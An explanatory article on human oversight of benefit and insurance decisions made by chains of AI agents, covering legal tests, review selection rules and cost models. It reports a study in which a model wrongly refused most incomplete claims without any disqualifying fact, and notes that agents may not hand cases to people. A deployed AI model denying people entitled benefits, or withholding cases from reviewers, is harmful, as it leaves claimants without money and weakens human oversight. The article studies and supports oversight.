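# Human review of decisions made by systems of AI agents in institutions

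## Decision systems built from several AI agents, and the people who check them

In human review of automated decisions, a person examines what a computer system has decided about somebody and can change it. The decision may be whether a claimant gets unemployment benefit, an insurer pays a claim for spoiled food, or a job applicant gets an interview. Software has produced such decisions for decades, but some institutions have recently begun to chain several AI systems together, so that one reads the documents, another applies the rules and a third checks the result. A person may review the result at the end, only when a case looks unusual, or not at all.

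Officials disagree about how much checking people should still do. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, says his department no longer has the staff for this checking and that AI tools should do the work and report back. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection defended human involvement at the same event. Rojas is responsible for IT systems, not benefit claims, but others make the same argument about casework. The US agency that oversees trucking firms handles about 500,000 inspections a year, and its technology chief argues in FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* that a person in the loop will always be the "limiting factor". US states that face federal penalties for errors in food benefits are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan applications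 before paying benefits, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026).

### From fixed rules to AI agents

A decision engine is software, with or without machine learning, that produces a decision or recommendation about an individual case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, uses an equally broad scope in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which covers programs that follow predefined rules as well as those that learn from data.

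The earliest decision systems used fixed rules. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, trace them to the legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, which turned a statute into a decision tree with one node for each fact that mattered. Such a tree handled a test like "twenty weeks of employment" well but one like "good cause" badly. Experts had to translate each provision by hand and start again when the law changed. But when a fact was missing, the program stopped. Michigan's automated unemployment system did not stop when facts were missing, and in 2015 it falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud. Many lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered.

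Developers fit a scoring model to past cases, and it returns a number or a category for each new one. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using one in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the score, and the EDPS treats the case as a warning that a tool meant to support decisions can end up making them. Psychologists call the tendency to accept an automated output and overlook the evidence against it automation bias. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is now testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review and leaves staff to decide what happens to them, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Selection alone can burden a claimant, since by one research group's count only 21 per cent of these reviews find a payment error.

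Unlike the old decision trees, language models can read an employer's letter and judge whether a pay cut was unreasonable, but they are much worse at recognising when they lack the facts to decide. With help from Colorado's labour department, Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions on unemployment benefit and left a legally necessary fact out of more than half of them. Four leading AI systems of the time were given the statutes and official guidance, but on average they recognised only 15 per cent of the incomplete cases as incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the claim in 68 per cent of those cases, although nothing in the files disqualified the claimant. Explicit instructions to hold back helped with incomplete cases, where GPT 5.2's score rose from 30 to 90 per cent, but its score on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 per cent. Newer models may well score higher. For review, the kind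 of error matters more than the exact rate, because a decision without a factual basis can sound as confident as a sound one.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that works in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe a loop in which the system plans a next step, acts through a tool such as a database query, observes the outcome and repeats. Ordinary software passes the model's outputs to the tools and returns the results, and it can hold an action until a person approves it. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems in which several co-ordinated agents split a task among themselves and work on it over long periods with little supervision.

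### How institutions chain agents

In a multi-agent pipeline, several AI agents pass a case from one to the next until they reach a decision. The stages tend to follow the division of labour in an office. An intake agent turns forms and documents into structured data, an assessment agent applies the eligibility rules, a checking agent approves or corrects the result, and a final agent issues the letter or starts the payment.

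The insurer Allianz has used such a chain in Australia since July 2025 to handle claims for food spoiled in power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* lists seven agents. A planner starts the workflow, and a cyber agent monitors data security. Three more verify the policy, look for a matching weather event and check for signs of fraud. The sixth calculates the payout, and the seventh summarises the others' work for an employee, who makes the payment decision. The process takes less than five minutes from filing to this last human step. Microsoft's *Improve benefits eligibility determination and distribution with AI automations* outlines a similar chain for public agencies, from intake to disbursement. This is a vendor's description of what is on sale, so it isn't evidence that agencies run such systems.

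Much depends on what one agent hands to the next. A triage agent can pass on a fixed set of fields, such as claim number, date of incident, amount and supporting documents, or it can write a paragraph. Reid and colleagues favour the fields, because software can spot an empty one, whereas the next agent may fill a gap in a paragraph with a guess. (Chains have other failures of their own, which single systems lack.)

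Splitting the work among agents can also improve accuracy. Afane and colleagues built a three-stage system in which one agent lists every fact the law requires, a second marks each as present or missing, and a third reviews both lists and can overrule them. The system then either decides or reports which facts it still needs. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every test, accuracy was 42 per cent with a plain prompt, 64 per cent with detailed instructions and 89 per cent with the three stages. Merging two of the three roles lowered accuracy to 77 or 78 per cent, no better than one agent doing everything. The tests used written questions under one state's law, so the gain on live claims could be smaller. Still, a list of missing facts gives a human reviewer a much better starting point than a verdict alone.

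Chains like these were not yet common in mid-2026. The insurers, banks, online marketplaces and other companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents on purpose. When they did, the system was usually narrow, with discrete hand-offs and often only one agent active at a time.

### Before, during and after

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for quite different arrangements, sometimes within one company. Allianz states that payout decisions in the food-spoilage scheme are never automated. In its German pet insurance, full automation handled 49.7 per cent of claims in 2025, and people took over where the system was uncertain, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Allianz can apply the phrase to both because it asks only that designated people monitor the AI and be able to step in. For claimants, the difference is that a person looks at a food-spoilage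 claim before anything happens, while perhaps nobody ever looks at a pet insurance claim that is handled automatically.

Human review can be classified more clearly by when the person acts. When review happens before a decision takes effect, a reviewer must approve the system's decision or replace it before anything goes out. Replacing or reversing the system's decision is called an override. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers oversight at this stage potentially the most important, since a person can still prevent the harm. Reviewing cases this way also takes a lot of staff time.

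Supervising a running system is cheaper than approving each case. Someone watches the flow of decisions and can halt it. That power has to be real, and Reid and colleagues say it includes stopping an agent, pausing the workflow, cutting off its tools, rolling back actions or forcing a return to manual work. Rojas envisions a similar arrangement for the Agriculture Department. The weakness is that decisions keep going out until the supervisor notices a problem, and a single wrong refusal among hundreds of sound ones is hard to spot.

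Review after a decision includes audits, appeals and statistical comparison. Allianz, for example, uses management dashboards to compare its AI outputs with the outcomes of claims. A later review can correct a wrong refusal, but by then the claimant may have gone weeks without money. An institution can combine all three kinds of review, and cases can move between them by escalation, which means passing a case from the system to a person, or from one person to another with more authority.

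Timing leaves open what the person is looking at. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate the task layer, where the AI system and its users do the work, from an oversight layer that monitors the work and intervenes in it. They divide oversight into at least three levels and illustrate them from a hospital:

- **Real-time oversight** concerns single outputs. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient.
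- **Systemic oversight** concerns patterns across many cases. A designer notices that the model's performance is drifting and retrains it.
- **Compliance oversight** concerns legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining.

At every level, the person repeats the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. The levels describe roles, so one radiologist can use the system, correct its report and flag a recurring fault to the developers. In a benefits agency, the equivalent roles would belong to a caseworker, the team that maintains the pipeline, and the legal or audit office.

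Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many agents, because interactions between the parts produce behaviour that people struggle to interpret. If they are right, more of the oversight has to happen at the systemic level, which can reduce future wrong refusals but doesn't help a person whose claim has already been wrongly refused.

### What a reviewer needs

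Putting a person at any of these points does not guarantee that the oversight works. Whether it counts as human involvement in law is a separate question. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and derives four conditions that the person must meet.

The first is causal power, the means to intervene. Reviewers lack it if the stop button doesn't work or if nobody acts on what they do. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

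Epistemic access means knowing enough about the case, the system and the likely effect of stepping in. A benefits reviewer who can override a decision still lacks epistemic access if they see only the word "refused" and not the employer's letter. Sterz and colleagues require enough knowledge to do the job, not perfect knowledge.

Their third condition, self-control, requires that the reviewer be free to choose any of the available actions and able to carry it through, which takes a clear head and sustained attention. Someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which nothing ever happens will stop paying attention, however well informed they are.

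The last requirement is fitting intentions, which means the reviewer has to want to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must pick the strongest candidates and also guard against unfair rankings has two jobs that can conflict. A reviewer who must write a report after every override may let a doubtful decision stand to avoid the paperwork. In the worst case, the reviewer discriminates against people by misusing the power to override.

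Any of the four conditions can fail on its own, and strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. More training will not help a reviewer whose corrections have no effect. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An institution therefore cannot fairly blame an employee whom it names as the final reviewer but gives neither the time nor the information to disagree.

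All four conditions come in degrees, and the paper leaves open how much of each is enough in a given setting. The conditions help to locate a fault in an arrangement, but an agency has to count to find out how many wrong decisions its reviewers will catch.

### An invented benefits agency

In an invented example, an agency's AI agents decide 1,000 benefit claims a day. Fifty of the decisions are wrong, meaning that the agency's own rules, applied to the true facts, would give a different result. Of these, 25 are wrong refusals, which leave people without money they are entitled to, and 25 are wrong awards, which the agency may later try to recover. Four reviewers each have six hours a day for checking, or 1,440 minutes in total. A real agency would not know how many decisions were wrong, or which ones.

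Three quantities describe how such an arrangement performs.

The error rate, *e*, is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong before any person reviews them, so it describes the agents alone. Here it is 50 out of 1,000, or 5 per cent.

The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong decisions put before a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. An error that the reviewer notices but leaves uncorrected does not count as caught. A wrong refusal sent to the claimant without review does not affect *d*, so an agency can have excellent reviewers and still send out most of its mistakes.

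The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of reviewed correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. For example, a reviewer who turns a correct award into a refusal adds an error that the agents did not make. In this agency, correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so even a small *f* can affect many claimants.

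## What the law counts as human involvement

European data protection law has special rules for decisions that software makes alone. An agency whose AI agents decide 1,000 claims a day therefore needs to know whether its four reviewers count as taking part. Lawyers judge this by the reviewers' powers and knowledge and by when they step in, not by how many errors they catch.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

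The central EU provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea behind it to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing human behaviour solely by automated processing.

Article 22 applies only to a decision about a person that has a legal or "similarly significant" effect and rests solely on automated processing. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's own examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

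Most of the difficulty lies in the word "solely". The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". They rejected the literal reading, under which one click by an employee would take a decision outside Article 22. A decision is therefore solely automated if an institution takes it without meaningful human involvement, even if an employee approves every output.

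The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an institution can break it even if nobody objects. Solely automated decisions remain lawful where they are necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises them, or where the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency would realistically have to rely on legislation, since someone who needs the money can hardly consent freely. The conditions are stricter when the data concern health, as in a sickness claim.

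The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the word "decision" in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. An applicant whom a bank had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that the score itself can be an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

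The judges wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, Article 22 would apply to the bank, which could not explain the score, but not to the bureau that knew the formula. For a chain of AI agents, the judgment means that the legally relevant decision may come well before the last step. But the Court set no threshold for how heavily the later decision-maker must rely on the score. A bank that follows the score 95 per cent of the time presumably draws strongly on it, but it is much less clear whether a bank that follows it 60 per cent of the time does.

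In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for unlawful automated decision-making, after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or poor customer ratings, and the drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended. The fine also covers Uber's failure to inform drivers properly.

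Uber has appealed. The company told Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, which the authority disputes. The authority also objected to the temporary suspensions. If its view survives the appeal, later human review will not remedy an automated step that has already cost someone their income.

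### The UK's reform

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, enacted in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Article 22A turns the earlier guidance into statute by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

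The legal consequences changed more than the definition. The EU bans solely automated decisions with significant effects, with some exceptions, whereas the UK now permits most of them if the institution provides safeguards, including a way to contest the result. The UK still bans those that use sensitive data such as health records, even in part, unless the person explicitly consents, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. The invented agency could therefore let its agents decide ordinary unemployment claims alone, with safeguards, but it would need one of those extra grounds for claims that depend on medical evidence.

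The police and intelligence services face looser tests. For the police, the amended *Data Protection Act 2018* covers only decisions with adverse effects. A force can also withhold the safeguards where they would, for example, prejudice an investigation, as long as someone meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, the 2025 Act treats a decision as entirely automated only if no person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An intelligence officer who never uses that opportunity would apparently still count as human involvement, although a benefits officer in the same position would not.

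### What the ICO expects of a reviewer

The 2025 Act doesn't define "meaningful", so institutions look to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Its draft guidance of 31 March 2026 includes the chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, in which ADM stands for automated decision-making. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a meaningful review requires a person who

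- assesses the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome;
- can influence the outcome, and has the discretion and authority to alter it;
- has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- takes into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants institutions to apply these criteria to every decision about a person and to record how the reviewer was involved. Spot checks aren't enough, because if the agency's reviewers examined every tenth claim, however carefully, the other 900 decisions that day would still be solely automated. The draft also excludes people who only design the system or type in the data, because they don't weigh the individual result.

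A review counts only if it happens before the institution applies the decision. Even a thorough review is too late if the refusal letter has already gone out. The ICO counts it as meaningful involvement when a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. It does not count a case where a bank's software sets credit limits in real time and a person looks at a limit only if the customer challenges it.

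The draft also counts something as a decision only if it involves some evaluation of personal information. A shop's software that rejects a type of payment card does not meet this test, because it only applies a choice that a person made earlier. By this logic, applying an upper age limit in the agency's software might not count as a decision by the system, while judging whether a claimant had good cause to resign would. The distinction is sensible for payment cards but awkward for benefits, because a claimant rejected under a badly written fixed rule may end up with fewer safeguards than one rejected by an AI agent.

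None of this was final by late 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reported that the final guidance would follow in the summer. The ICO's *Technology* page later gave the date as winter 2026, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice will build on the guidance, but Arnold & Porter does not expect it to take effect until 2027.

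Most organisations appear to believe they already review enough. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government study in which 84 per cent of organisations that use AI reported checking its outputs and only 2 per cent reported no oversight at all. These figures are self-reported, and "checking" may fall well short of the ICO's criteria. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the ICO found that recruitment tools which employers called decision support often made the decisions.

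### Oversight as a duty in the EU AI Act

Meaningful human review takes a decision outside the restriction on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate products. Human oversight is one of several duties it attaches to high-risk systems, and fulfilling that duty doesn't remove the others.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. An exception covers systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but it never applies to systems that profile people. So adding a reviewer at the end of the pipeline doesn't by itself take the agency's system out of the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission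 guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider also cannot avoid that class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its marketing promotes them.

The Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. It does not cover software that only executes rules written by people, although such software can still make a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

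Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The Act mentions automation bias, but it requires only that overseers can remain aware of it and doesn't require proof that they resist it.

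Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Together the two articles ensure that a means of intervention exists and that a competent person is in charge of it. Neither requires that person to look at every case, so an agency could comply with both and still make decisions that the GDPR counts as solely automated.

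An agency that assembles its own pipeline may have to meet the duties of both provider and deployer. On the Commission's reading, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk can take on a provider's obligations. A benefits office that connects several general-purpose AI agents to assess claims could not then hold the developer responsible for everything Article 14 requires.

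The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for one use, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a street camera with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate.

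If two reviewers each independently caught 60 per cent of false matches, only 16 per cent would get past both. The real benefit of a second reviewer is probably smaller, because both look at the same blurred picture and their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. There is no such requirement for a second reviewer in benefit claims, however much money is at stake.

Claimants will have to wait for the high-risk duties. The AI Omnibus amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety assessment. Systems in use before the rules start are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

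### California and Singapore

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in regulations that apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

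The phrase about other relevant information may prove important. The ICO's draft directs the reviewer to the data and factors on which the system based its decision. Suppose an intake agent overlooks the second page of an employer's letter. That page played no part in the decision, so a reviewer could follow the ICO's wording closely and never open it. Under California's wording the reviewer has to consider it if it is relevant. (The invented agency would not fall under the Californian rules, which bind businesses and not government bodies.)

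In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's banks and insurers, proposed guidelines on AI risk management that expressly cover AI agents. Each firm would rate the risk that each use of AI poses to the firm and its customers, based on the use's impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The firm would then match its controls, including human oversight, to the rating. A bank might let an agent sort incoming mail unsupervised but have an employee approve each loan refusal. This approach avoids the argument over what "solely" means, but the firm does the rating itself, and customers gain no individual right to a human decision.

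### Which stage is the decision?

Legal tests that refer to "the decision" are hard to apply when a case passes through several stages. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) examined Article 22 using stylised examples of such processes and found five complications, one of which is where to locate the decision. They also pointed out that a process with adequate human input overall can be fully automated for some of the people subject to it, and that an early automated step can rule out outcomes before any person sees the case.

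Suppose the agency's intake agent closes some claims as incomplete, and the reviewers see only what the later agents produce. One claimant sent the employer's letter, but the agent misread the scan and closed the claim. This denies the claimant the benefit, at least for now, with no human involved. The decision on this claim was solely automated, however carefully the reviewers treat the others. It may not even appear in the agency's statistics as a refusal.

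A subtler problem arises when the intake agent passes the claim on but records a dismissal as a resignation. The assessment agent applies the rules correctly to the wrong fact and refuses the claim. A reviewer then reads a consistent summary and confirms the refusal. Formally, a person with full authority made this decision, but the intake agent effectively determined it because every later step depended on what it had recorded.

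SCHUFA supports treating the early step as the decision, since the later stages drew strongly on it. But the score in SCHUFA was an evaluation of a person that one company sold to others, whereas the intake agent's entry is a single fact that moves between programs inside one agency. A court could reasonably treat the entry as an input to the decision. The claimant might do better to argue that the review was not meaningful, because the reviewer never saw the letter.

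Binns and Veale also asked whether a decision is significant because of its possible effects on people or only because of its actual effect on a particular person. If the agency's software flags claims for a fraud check, most people may notice nothing while a few lose weeks of income. Under the ICO's draft, an institution that cannot confidently tell the two groups apart should apply the safeguards to everyone. The ICO also counts approving a benefit as a legal effect, so an institution that reviews only refusals is still making solely automated decisions when it grants awards.

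In October 2026 the ICO published a call for evidence on AI agents. Organisations must assess the whole workflow, not just one decision, and human input at one point in a chain will not necessarily be meaningful, according to The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). The ICO also expects logs that let an organisation reconstruct what happened. It is concerned that inaccurate information can spread along the chain into later decisions, according to TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026). Guidance based on the responses is due in spring 2027, according to the ICO's Malcolm (2026) in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*.

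Looking at the whole workflow works well for the prematurely closed claim, which would be obvious in a complete map of the process. It helps less with the false resignation. The agency could have a person verify every fact the intake agent extracts, but then it would save little work. It could instead give the final reviewer the original documents, which would mean fewer but longer reviews. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators would find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic processes, and the ICO's 2026 position still lets the institution choose between these options.

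### What the rules leave open

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review, because a warning about lateness and a disability claim need very different amounts of attention, and any single number would be wrong for one of them. If the agency's four reviewers divided their 1,440 minutes equally among 1,000 claims, each claim would get about 86 seconds. Even with excellent training and full authority to change the result, few people could compare an employer's letter with the eligibility rules that quickly. A regulator could find that such a review was only a token, but the agency has no figure to plan by.

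The rules don't set a minimum catch rate either. Suppose the agency's reviewers look at all 1,000 decisions, meet every criterion in the ICO's draft and correct 5 of the 50 wrong ones, a catch rate of 10 per cent. If they also wrongly change 1 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, they add nine or ten new errors. The agency would then send out more wrong decisions than it would have without review, but could still argue that each one had meaningful human involvement. Such a low catch rate would be good evidence against the agency, but none of the rules expressly requires the agency to measure it.

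The ICO's criteria correspond to two of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. Authority to alter the outcome corresponds to causal power, and training and access to the data correspond to epistemic access. The criteria don't address the other two conditions, which concern whether the reviewer can stay attentive over hundreds of files and whether they want to find mistakes.

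The UK government could make the test more precise without a new Act. Article 22D allows the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations specifying which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. For example, a regulation could disqualify any benefit review shorter than a few minutes. Inspectors could easily check this from the logs, although a reviewer could meet the time limit by leaving a file open without reading it.

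## Which decisions reach a person

At 86 seconds per claim, the invented agency's four reviewers can't check 1,000 decisions properly. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, they can read 96 claims a day, and the other 904 decisions go out unread. The agency needs a rule for choosing the 96, and reviewers, however good, can't correct errors in the claims that the rule leaves out.

### Six selection rules

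An institution can send every case to a person, or it can select cases for review in one of five ways. Each method needs different information and leaves different errors undiscovered.

| Selection rule | What it needs | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | Enough reviewers | None in principle, but haste hides many |
| Fixed categories, such as all refusals | Categories and correct labels | Errors in other categories or in mislabelled cases |
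| Confidence threshold | A confidence figure for each decision | Errors the system makes confidently |
| Risk score | Records of past errors or losses | New kinds of error |
| Random sample | A complete list of decisions | Most errors, since most cases fall outside the sample |
| The agent's own request | An agent that recognises when it is stuck | Errors the agent does not notice |

Fixed categories are the easiest to explain and audit. If the agency sends all refusals to a person, reviewers get a chance to correct the 25 wrong refusals. The 25 wrong awards go out unread, and some claimants will later have to pay money back. The rule also depends on correct labels, so it would miss a claim that the intake agent had wrongly closed as incomplete. A fixed category also does not adjust to the staff available. If 300 of the 1,000 decisions were refusals, the reviewers would have less than five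 minutes for each.

Reid and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. People would still review actions that are irreversible, high-impact, novel or low-confidence, or that reach outside the organisation. It isn't obvious which benefits decisions count as reversible. An agency that wrongly refuses a claim can pay the arrears later, but this does not undo an eviction that the refusal led to.

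A risk score estimates how likely a decision is to be wrong, or how much harm it would do, from features of the case such as the sum at stake or the number of past employers. The score does not have to depend on the deciding system's confidence, so it can identify errors that a confidence threshold misses. But developers usually fit such scores to errors that people have already found, so a decision with a new kind of error may get a low score. Some warning signs can be detected without a score. The EDPS gives the example of income records that conflict with a claimant's declared income, which ordinary software can detect by comparing the two figures.

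An agent can also stop and ask for help. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes this as one of three ways to trigger a review. Designers can set checkpoints for particular actions, and the orchestrator, the software that coordinates the agents, can call for a person when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs. An agent's request goes through the orchestrator, so it may never reach a person. In test runs of the paper's prototype, a supply-chain system paused for review about nine times per run. A script approved every request, so the runs measure how often the system would interrupt a person but not how well that person would judge. Even one pause per claim would bring the agency back to 86 seconds.

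The EDPS considers it unfounded to assume that systems will hand over atypical cases by themselves. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers have built in a way to hand over. The agent also has to notice the problem first, and the systems that Afane and colleagues tested seldom noticed that a fact was missing. (An appeal can bring a case to a person too, but the claimant has to start it.)

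### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a decision has probability *p* of being wrong, a wrong decision costs *L*, and a review costs *c*. Without review, the expected loss is *p·L*. With review, the agency always pays *c*. It also bears the loss from errors that the reviewer misses, *p·(1−d)·L*, and from correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes, *(1−p)·f·L*. Review pays when

*p·L > c + p·(1−d)·L + (1−p)·f·L*

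Subtracting the missed errors from both sides gives

*p·d·L > c + (1−p)·f·L*

The left side is the loss the reviewer can be expected to prevent. The right side is the price of the review plus the damage the reviewer can be expected to do.

Suppose a review costs €10 in staff time, a wrong decision costs €500, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of wrong decisions but overturn 1 per cent of correct ones. For an average claim, with a 5 per cent chance of error, review prevents €15 of expected loss and costs €14.75, including the expected loss from correct decisions overturned. For a claim with a 20 per cent chance of error, it prevents €60 and costs €14. The break-even point is an error probability of about 4.9 per cent. Even if reviews took no staff time, they would do more harm than good below about 1.6 per cent, because reviewers would overturn more correct decisions than they fixed wrong ones.

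The result depends heavily on *L*, which is partly a moral judgement. An agency that counted only its own money would set a high *L* for wrong awards and almost none for wrong refusals, since a wrong refusal saves it money. Hardly any refusals would then go to a person. Using one *L* for both kinds of mistake is also a simplification, because a reviewer who changes a correct refusal creates a wrong award, which has different consequences from a wrong refusal.

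If the reviewer catches every error and never overturns a correct decision, the formula simplifies to *p > c/L*. This is essentially the reject rule that C. K. Chow derived in 1957 for machines that read characters. Under this rule, a machine should decline to classify a character when the probability of a mistake exceeds the loss from declining divided by the loss from a mistake.

### Learning to defer

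Chow's rule depends only on how likely the machine is to be wrong. But a claim that is hard for the software may be just as hard for the reviewer, and then handing it over achieves little. In "learning to defer", developers train a model to hand over the cases that people handle better than it does.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) sets out the standard rule, under which the system hands a case to a person if that person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If the model is 70 per cent likely to be right about one claim and the reviewer 65 per cent, the model keeps that claim. If the model is 90 per cent likely to be right about a second claim, but the reviewer knows the local employer and is 97 per cent likely to be right, the second claim goes to the reviewer. A simple threshold on the model's confidence would have sent the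 first claim to the reviewer instead.

To train such a system, developers add a "defer" option to the model's existing options, such as "award" and "refuse". For each past case, the training data contain the correct answer and the answer a person gave. Training always strengthens the output for the correct answer, and strengthens "defer" only if the person was right. The system hands a new case to a person when "defer" scores at least as high as the other options. An agency would need many past claims with both a reviewer's decision and a reliable correct answer. The person decides a deferred case outright rather than checking a proposal, so the person's accuracy is not the same as *d*.

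Recent work allows for changes in a person's accuracy over the day. Mou and colleagues let the system take account of the time and the person's recent record. They tested it on image classification with simulated people, whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. The combined accuracy of model and person was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points higher than with a standard system. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, though there was too little data to confirm this for one annotator.

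*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) adds upper and lower limits on the share of cases that go to the person. In their simulations, dividing the cases between a model and a person who tires was more accurate than leaving them all to either one. The lower limit could be useful to an institution because it prevents the system from gradually coming to handle every case itself.

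Neither study tested benefit claims or anything like them. Both systems also raise a problem of principle, because they protect accuracy by sending a tired reviewer fewer cases. Mou and colleagues warn that this reduces human oversight if the model is wrong. In a benefits agency, the same claim could also get a human decision at nine in the morning but not at four in the afternoon.

### What 96 reviews can achieve

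Suppose the agency sets a confidence threshold that sends 96 claims to reviewers, and these contain 20 of the day's 50 errors. The threshold selects well, because the error rate among these claims is 21 per cent, against 5 per cent overall. If the reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors they see, they correct 12 and miss 8. They never see the other 30, so 38 wrong decisions go out.

Far more errors get through because the selection rule doesn't send them to a reviewer than because a reviewer misses them. If the reviewers were perfect but the threshold stayed the same, 30 wrong decisions would still go out. If the reviewers stayed the same but a better rule included all 50 errors in the 96 claims they review, only 20 would. No real rule is that good, but an agency that spends its whole budget on training reviewers is probably neglecting the larger problem.

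A random sample of 96 claims would contain about 5 errors, of which the reviewers would correct 3. Random sampling is a poor way to fix mistakes, but it gives every decision the same chance of selection. The share of errors in the sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of *e*, provided the people who check it find every error, which takes more care than an ordinary review. Little can be inferred about the other 904 claims from the 21 per cent error rate among the low-confidence ones. One day's random sample has a margin of error of more than 4 percentage points either way, but 20 days of samples narrow it to about 1 point.

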